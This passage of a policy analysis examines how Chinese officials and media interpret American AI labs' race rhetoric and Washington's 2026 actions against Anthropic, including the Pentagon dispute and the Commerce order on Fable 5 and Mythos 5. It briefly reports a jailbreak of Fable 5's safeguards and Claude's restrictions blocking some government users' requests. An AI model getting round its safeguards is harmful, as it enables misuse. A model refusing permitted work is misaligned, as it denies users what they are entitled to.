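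Chinese outlets also disagreed about what Washington had done. After the White House meeting in early August, *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), from the nationalist news site Guancha (观察者网), reported that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from American safety tests. The same day, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua (新华网), reported that American open-weight models would be exempt. The White House did not intend to publish the framework, so both outlets relied on what people familiar with the meeting had told American reporters. Guancha's readers could have concluded that Washington was softening its stance on China, while Xinhua's could have concluded that it was favouring American companies.

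## American lab leaders' talk of a race, as read in China

The heads of American AI companies have been telling the US government since at least 2017 that the United States is racing China, usually when requesting something from it. Chinese officials can read most of what these executives publish. Whether they can learn anything about American intentions from these statements depends on whether the companies were repeating government policy, trying to change it or selling a product.

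### What the labs asked for

In a Washington Post article in July 2024, Sam Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and wanted governments and companies to make sure that democratic AI beat authoritarian AI (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he proposed a US-led global coalition and complained that Washington wasn't taking the matter seriously enough. For a Chinese reader, this complaint was useful evidence that Altman was probably not speaking for his government, because he was urging it to do more.

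Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China obtained the chips too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not obtain them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and America and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one because AI can help build better AI. Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

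Amodei added in a footnote that he wanted to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Beijing had little reason to find this reassuring, because he could not impose the controls himself or promise how an American government with a lasting advantage would behave.

In March 2025 the companies sent the White House suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Just Security found concern about China in nearly every submission, but Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that the companies disagreed about how to thwart China. The requests below come from Anthropic (2025), Lehane (for OpenAI), and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025, for Google).

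| Company | Requests about foreign access | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Controls on Nvidia's H20 chip; anti-smuggling agreements with countries that host large data centres; more money for enforcement | Federal testing of powerful models; 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |
| OpenAI | Three tiers of countries, with China and its partners barred from "democratic AI"; coordinated bans on Huawei chips | Relief from state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted work; public credit for infrastructure |
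| Google | "Balanced" export controls | Relief from state AI laws; public investment; partnerships with national laboratories |

OpenAI linked even its copyright request to competition with China. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if its companies had to pay for data.

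OpenAI's definition of democratic AI also includes preventing governments from using AI to threaten or coerce other states. It would be reassuring if Washington adopted this principle, but a company can only recommend it.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its fullest statement about competition with China on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing and Congress was debating export controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* described the timing as no coincidence.

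Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible worlds. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. China cannot match American labs' 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies set the rules for AI, most of the world runs on American systems, and the United States has more leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the other world, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad, while its military hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure.

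The 12 to 24 months are a hope for 2028. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months" and said that even this was uncertain. It asked for three policies to lengthen the lead:

- Tighten controls on chip smuggling, on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and on chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
- Restrict Chinese access to American models and punish distillation, for instance by making clear in law that what Anthropic calls "distillation attacks" are illegal.
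- Promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers abroad.

Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finishing line, but the company also wrote of a "race for compute" (computing power). It said it hoped for peaceful relations and supported safety talks with Chinese experts. But it thought such talks would go best if America was far ahead, so a Chinese official might well take the offer as an invitation to negotiate from weakness.

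Still, companies ask for policies their governments have not adopted, and lab requests have been a poor guide to what Washington would do next. When Anthropic published the 2028 paper in May 2026, the Commerce Department was approving sales of hundreds of thousands of H200 chips to China. A Chinese analyst could point out that Washington restricted the H20 five weeks after Anthropic asked it to, but Washington later let the H20 back in and approved the much stronger H200, both against Anthropic's advice. The analyst could also cite the November 2026 rule restricting Chinese use of overseas data centres, which came six months after the paper, but the Megaspeed affair explains that rule better.

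### How Chinese outlets answered

Science and Technology Daily, an official newspaper, responded to the 2028 paper twice. Six days later, Tang and Hu's short comment, *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (2026), said that the company was protecting its business. In June, the newspaper's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) developed the argument, treating the paper as a lobbying document with three aims: to make Anthropic's technology look superior, to weaken competitors and to win sales abroad. Its reporters noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year. They also noted that its models cost dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's, and suggested that the company lower its prices.

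This account is enough to attribute the paper to Anthropic rather than to the US government. All three policies would help Anthropic against Chinese competitors, so its own interests suffice to explain the paper. Amodei may also believe everything in it, as he has asked for much the same controls since January 2025. He did so again in July 2026, when he also called for mandatory safety tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Even if he is sincere, that does not make his views American policy.

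The tone changed in September, when Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development in which he warned of a Chinese lead. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering, days before Xi's visit to Washington. The ministry's reply does not show that it took Amodei for a government spokesman, since it may have replied because it feared his lobbying would succeed.

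*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), also in the Global Times, comes closest to treating the labs and the government as one actor. It groups American policymakers and tech leaders together as putting competition with China first, then moves from their shared outlook to remarks by Trump.

The commercial reading was the most common of these. Of seven responses from official newspapers and the Foreign Ministry in 2026, four explained the labs' statements by business interests: the two in Science and Technology Daily, the China Daily column on closed models and a Global Times report carried by People's Daily Online. The editorial and the ministry attacked Amodei's politics, and only Chen's article treated the companies and the government as one. The sample is small, and the Global Times used all three approaches within about a day, which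 suggests that its editors were looking for whatever would discredit Amodei. Newspaper commentary also cannot show how Chinese strategists read the labs. Specialists may be more ready than journalists to treat a company and its government as one, as the military researchers did when they described AlphaGo as American state power.

### Ding's objections to the 2028 paper

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, compared Anthropic's position to religious dogma. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* sets out seven assumptions that he rejects or doubts:

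- **The decisive years are close.** Amodei's deadline was 2026–2027 and is now 2028, and Ding has heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away.
- **New abilities spread almost at once.** Anthropic says that a government could field a new military capability in weeks. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics.
- **China would adopt AI faster.** Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.
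- **Only two futures are possible.** American and Chinese AI are already entangled. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a Chinese model.
- **Beijing would get first use of a Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.** Ding grants that this has some validity, because China has rules on reporting software flaws, but the rules are vague.
- **Chinese labs depend on distillation.** He doubts that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books, is the right accuser.
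- **Close competition makes developers careless.** Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and he thinks tighter chip controls would damage cooperation on safety.

The shifting deadline is a weaker point than it looks, because Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI to *have arrived* by 2028, which is compatible with arrival in 2026 or 2027.

The most important disagreement is about how fast AI will change the balance of power. If it takes ten years or more, a lead of 12 to 24 months matters little, and the long-run drawback of the controls, that they push China to build its own chips, matters more. Ding's historical cases are of technologies that could not do research, and the best direct reply, a reader's comment under his post, was that Ding had barely considered the chance of AI improving massively in a short time by speeding up its own development.

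Using AI for hacking also requires much less reorganisation than using it in an army or a factory. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Ding replies that the exercise also showed how well defended much of their software already was. So "weeks, not years" is a believable timescale for finding software flaws, but a much more doubtful one for changing how armies fight. A planner in Beijing who accepted Anthropic's timescale would have good reason to fear an American lead, regardless of who wrote the paper.

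### Who persuaded whom in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest account of the lobbying. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the think tanks the article discusses and has close links to Anthropic. In 2017, Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when Facebook (now Meta) faced regulation over a privacy scandal. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing said the bill would let China take the lead. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper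 advertisement telling him that America had to win the "AI war".

Companies have used the Chinese threat to support opposite requests. Anthropic wants fewer chips sold to China so America stays ahead, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. At least one of them is wrong about how to beat China, and each is asking for what suits its business.

Officials had their own reasons to worry about China, though. Beijing announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI, and in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Transformer traces those controls to officials who came from think tanks and research institutes.

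The Trump administration had also settled on the language before the labs sent in their submissions. Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025 made "global dominance" in AI official policy, and seven weeks later OpenAI quoted the phrase at the top of its submission. The administration called the finished plan *Winning the Race*. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the recommendations reflected its own. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* also called strict export controls a crucial next step, so the company had not got everything it wanted.

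Most likely, American officials already believed in a contest with China, and the companies influenced what the government did in the name of that contest. The companies may have had more influence on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate permanently. Transformer reports that this idea spread among Biden's advisers after ChatGPT's release, helped by technology leaders, investors and foundations. Several of Trump's advisers rejected it. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology.

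Beijing therefore hears "race" used for two different contests. Sacks described a competition for customers, in which China could lose one year and recover later. Amodei described a contest in which the loser might never catch up, which a rival government has much more reason to fear.

### Whether China is racing

Amodei's kind of race requires China to be competing for the same goal. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, but cautiously. Transformer adds that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan describes the country as "AI-pilled but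 not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but mostly want it in factories, hospitals and government offices.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. They see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story of a race.

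There is also evidence on the other side. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, told Brookings that the idea of a race is more "baked into the dynamic" in China than in America, where politicians use it to justify policies after the fact. Liang Wenfeng has said DeepSeek's aim is AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI his company's primary objective. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

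Most of this evidence concerns companies. An American who assumes that Xi shares Liang's ambition makes the same mistake as a Chinese analyst who assumes that Trump shares Amodei's. But the Chinese state has moved closer to DeepSeek since early 2025, so Liang's and Xi's ambitions may not stay separate.

Spending is a poor test of whether Beijing is racing to build AGI. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Chinese labs have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips, so they would spend less even if Beijing badly wanted AGI. A government that wanted to race but could not would also choose a policy of spreading modest models widely.

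Beijing blocked most imports of H200 chips that Chinese developers could have bought. Because this deprived them of computing power, it is stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions than the wording of a plan. A government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power by 2028 would probably have taken every H200 on offer and worried about Huawei's sales later. Blocking them makes more sense if Beijing was planning for a longer contest. Although the block does not rule out a secret programme, and Beijing could change its mind, on the public record through late 2026 some Chinese companies were trying to build AGI and their government was not organising a race to it.

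### How sales talk could start a race

Two governments can end up racing even if both would prefer not to. Suppose Beijing assigns these invented values to the possible outcomes: 4 if neither side races, 3 if only China races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the United States races. Let *p* be Beijing's estimate of the probability that the United States will race. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so Beijing should hold back only while *p* is below one third. If American lab leaders' talk of a race raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.40, Beijing would start to race even though its preferences had not changed. Washington, seeing this, would have more reason to race too.

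Beijing can protect itself from this trap by treating the labs' statements as advertising, as much of its press does, but only until Washington acts on them. An export rule limits Chinese labs just as much whether officials wrote it out of strategic conviction or because a company lobbied well. Brookings notes that Chinese policymakers now have more reason to pursue a fully self-reliant chip industry, and American companies can cite each step towards one as proof that China is racing. OpenAI had already used R1 this way, to show how close the competition was.

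Some people in Chinese labs have started to talk like competitors in an arms race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake him in his own speciality within a year. Liu wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would build the models anyway, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is only one researcher, and the race he describes is between companies. But his distrust of Anthropic gives him a reason to work faster even without an order from Beijing.

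The talk can also weaken people in China who want limits. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Because the line came from the White House, people in Shanghai didn't have to work out whether it represented the US government's position, as they would with a company's statement.

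## Anthropic in 2026: restricted by Washington, feared by Beijing

Between February and June 2026, the American government banned its agencies from using Anthropic's models, labelled the company a risk to military supply chains, and ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. Over the same months, people in Beijing began to describe Anthropic's Mythos models as a possible weapon against China. In the earlier cases, most of what companies did made commercial sense without any government order. But in June, Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from sale because of a government letter, so foreign observers could see what Washington can make a leading developer do.

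### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms of use were looser than the public's. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

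In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

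Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier could have a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The supply-chain designation is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

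Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that relied on them six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in court. Judge Rita Lin heard one case in San Francisco, and a federal appeals court in Washington heard the other.

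| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Court decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | No federal agency could use its products | Lin blocked it in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Military suppliers could do no business with it | Lin blocked it in August |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | Excluded it from national security systems | Lin struck it down in August |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law | Bars Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' Pentagon work | The appeals court upheld it in September |

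Lin thought the government's evidence was thin. Its whole written justification was a four-page memo, which relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic could access and disable a deployed model. By the time she ruled, on 27 August, the government had backed away from that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic, which officials blamed partly on the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She also noted that two days after writing the memo, its author had emailed Amodei about their contract talks, saying "we are very close here".

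A month later the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's views on AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and attributed it to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model.

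Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear does not depend on Anthropic having access to a deployed model, because the company also trains the next one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer spoke at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), which argued that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Lin accepted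 that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but the two courts disagreed about whether it could also call Anthropic a security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and by 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In September, the Pentagon was already about to finish moving its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

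The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic does not simply act for the American state. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic could have avoided this by accepting one clause. The dispute is weaker evidence of how the Pentagon means to use AI. A government planning mass surveillance would have insisted on the clause, but so would one that only disliked letting a supplier decide how it uses AI, and Hegseth wanted the same clause in every AI contract.

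Chinese planners had little reason to be reassured by Anthropic's two limits, because one protected only Americans and the other bound a single supplier that the Pentagon could replace. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day Trump banned Anthropic.

### The letter of 12 June

The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in the first week of June, according to Miller (2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, who had defended chip sales to China. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could have access to the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.

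Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. This is the clearest state-directed move in the cases so far. Outsiders have only press reports that Beijing told DeepSeek to support Huawei's chips, but a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent this letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Still, the government ordered Anthropic only to exclude foreigners, and it was Anthropic that decided it could not comply without excluding Americans too. Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

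The government did not publicly explain the order at the time. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials. The officials feared that attackers could use the jailbreak to get the model's help with hacking. The letter also cited a rule about technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some public basis for that concern in the models' reported capabilities.

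Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the order's standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law.

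Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor. Commerce's quick retreat fits Anthropic's account, but it would also fit if the government had privately obtained the changes it wanted.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed listed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and Anthropic's foreign employees to resume work on it. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the model Anthropic had put on general sale. Commerce ended the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records.

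Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to do any of this. The department often writes privately to a company to say that it needs a licence for particular exports, and it has used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* accepted that the method was familiar but called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Mayer Brown raised further objections:

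- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

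One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order within three weeks, which left the company little to challenge in court.

### How people in Beijing saw Mythos

Anthropic withheld the first Mythos model from the public in April but gave more than 40 organisations access through a scheme called Project Glasswing, which did not include China. Americans could see this as a company showing restraint by giving up sales, but from Beijing it looked as though one side had armed itself.

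Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology, put that view bluntly at a conference in Beijing on 24 June, while the Commerce order was still in force. He called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said American organisations could use it to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems, while the Chinese could not even get a glimpse of it. Shen (2026) reported in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou wanted China to build an equivalent so that each side could deter the other.

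The nuclear comparison is loose, because a model that finds weaknesses also helps its owner repair them. Zhou also sells cybersecurity and would profit from a national effort to match Mythos, so his speech is poor evidence of a Chinese government programme.

In August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials were worried about Mythos. According to the summary in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, they saw it as a potential offensive weapon and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary purposes. They were also drafting responses, such as sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to a restricted list, in case Washington moved first.

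The leak came shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, so it may have been partly a message to the Americans. If so, the threat in it was easy to make, because Anthropic does not operate in China and sanctions would have done very little harm to Beijing and not much more to the company. The officials' resentment should also be distinguished from their view of the US government, because the refusal to serve Chinese customers was Anthropic's own policy, apart from the 18 days in June.

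The most authoritative statement came in September from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main intelligence service. Writing in the internet regulator's journal, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some "countries and organizations" could now find weaknesses quickly and in large numbers, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He also did not mention China's own hacking.

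Chen wrote about what the models could do but was careful not to say who might use them. His list of six risks from AI began not with Mythos but with the danger that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and undermine the party's rule. A security minister also has his own reasons to stress foreign threats. Anthropic had also just published a report on a Chinese-speaking group, including two students in Hunan, that had used Claude to look for weaknesses in software.

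Still, the fear had some basis. Lin's order refers to news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had begun deploying Mythos in the spring. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was telling the courts that it could not trust Anthropic. Nothing public shows that the agency has used the model to attack anyone. But a Chinese planner would have been wrong to assume that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had cut off the American government's access to Mythos.

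### Chaos or control

Chinese commentators had started to interpret the Pentagon dispute months earlier. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, written within weeks of the ban, surveyed articles on social media and in official and semi-official outlets. Many commentators enjoyed the irony that Anthropic had long warned Washington about China and was now called a security risk by its own government. Amodei had once compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

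The commentators drew two lessons that are hard to reconcile. One outlet saw "chaos at the heart of US tech governance". Others saw a state imposing its will on companies, which in their view may choose whether to work for the military but cannot dictate how the military uses their technology. Gao Lingyun, a researcher quoted in the survey, said that "so-called 'national security'" had become a tool for making companies serve the government's interests. Some cited Anthropic's decision in February to relax its safety policy as further evidence that state priorities override company ethics.

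Several also applied OpenAI's warning about DeepSeek and state compulsion to American companies, asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington could compel access to it. Their case became stronger in June, when Commerce issued an order and Anthropic obeyed it within hours. In February, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act but had not done so.

The survey does not count how often each view appeared. State media had reason to like both, since one made America look incompetent and the other menacing. But which view is closer to the truth matters a great deal to a government trying to interpret American releases.

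### What Washington's silence is worth

Before June 2026, a foreign observer could learn almost nothing from the American government's silence when a company released a new model. Officials might have approved of the release, or disliked it but had no way to stop it. The June order made the second explanation less likely. Beijing's silence about DeepSeek's V4 had been modestly informative for the same reason. If Washington now lets an American company offer a powerful model worldwide, observers can reasonably infer that no official with the power to intervene thought the release bad enough to stop, but not that anyone in government wanted it.

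How much they learn depends on how well Washington chooses what to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that officials consider a particular release harmful. If officials would block 60 per cent of the releases they considered harmful and none of the others, their silence should lower the observer's estimate to about 15 per cent. If they would block only 30 per cent of the harmful ones, and 10 per cent of the others by mistake, silence should lower it only to 25 per cent. If they would block both kinds equally often, the estimate should stay at 30 per cent, however often they intervene.

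A lot of evidence suggests that Washington chooses badly. The government helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. It let the model go on sale, then blocked it after a tip from another company, through what Reddie calls a "frenzied process". Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that made cooperation on new models voluntary. Different parts of the government also pursued conflicting aims. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, and Trump met Amodei that weekend.

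The order may also have had more to do with Anthropic than with its models. Just Security noted that the government had not explained why it singled out one company, and that some people suspected a link to the Pentagon dispute. If officials were retaliating over that dispute, their silence about other companies' releases would reveal little about how they viewed those releases.

But on the day Lutnick eased the order, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose identities the government knew. The company, which Mayer Brown does not name, called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. It changed its release without receiving an order, and officials had evidently started to worry about a kind of model, not only about Anthropic.

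The disorder affects when and why Washington intervenes, but it casts little doubt on Washington's ability to do so. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken and was already fighting the government in two courts, yet it complied the same evening. Even if a judge eventually ruled that Commerce had exceeded its powers, few companies would want to defy such a letter while they waited. The government's silence is therefore stronger evidence than it was before June, though the figure is probably nearer to the 25 per cent in the example than to the 15.

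Official inaction is better evidence that officials can live with a model once it has been in wide use for several months, because by then researchers and rival companies have had time to raise alarms. Officials were silent when Fable 5 went on sale, but this turned out to be only because nobody had yet brought them a worrying demonstration.

A government's silence is harder to interpret when it can make requests privately. The developer that limited its release in June disclosed the government's request, but the next developer might not. Outsiders would then see only a silent government and a company delaying a product, apparently for its own reasons. With an open-weight model, officials have to act before the release, so their inaction afterwards shows only that it was too late to act.

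None of this does much to settle Beijing's worry about who might use Mythos against China. The American government can allow a company to sell a model abroad and still use a less restricted version for espionage. When Lutnick eased the June order, he approved American defenders of critical infrastructure as users. A Chinese security official could find that reasonable and still wonder what the NSA was doing with the same model.

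## Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the copying dispute, July 2026

The Commerce Department lifted its order on Anthropic's models on 30 June 2026, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. About two weeks later Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 and said it performed nearly as well as Fable. By the end of July, the White House had accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and China's commerce ministry had threatened to retaliate if Washington punished Chinese AI companies.

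| Date in 2026 | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses Moonshot and two other Chinese labs of distilling Claude | A company |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces K3 | A company |
| 17 July | Xi Jinping opens the World AI Conference in Shanghai | The Chinese government |
| 22 July | The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable; Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, warns of sanctions the same week | The US government |
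| 27 July | The commerce ministry rejects the charge; Moonshot publishes K3's weights | The Chinese government; a company |
| 19 November | An American rule on Chinese use of overseas data centres takes effect | The US government |

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, reports that Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable. Many observers, including Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese lab to need another six months to get this close to the leading American models. Axios reported that developers in blind tests preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces the parts of a program that users see. But Moonshot admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience"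 compared with Fable and OpenAI's best model, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

Shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell by 7 per cent the next day and SoftBank's by 9 per cent, much as in the DeepSeek shock. Shares in Z.ai, a Chinese rival of Moonshot, fell further, by almost 30 per cent. Investors evidently saw Moonshot as a competitor to other Chinese companies too, which is easy to forget when politicians discuss "Chinese AI".

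### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

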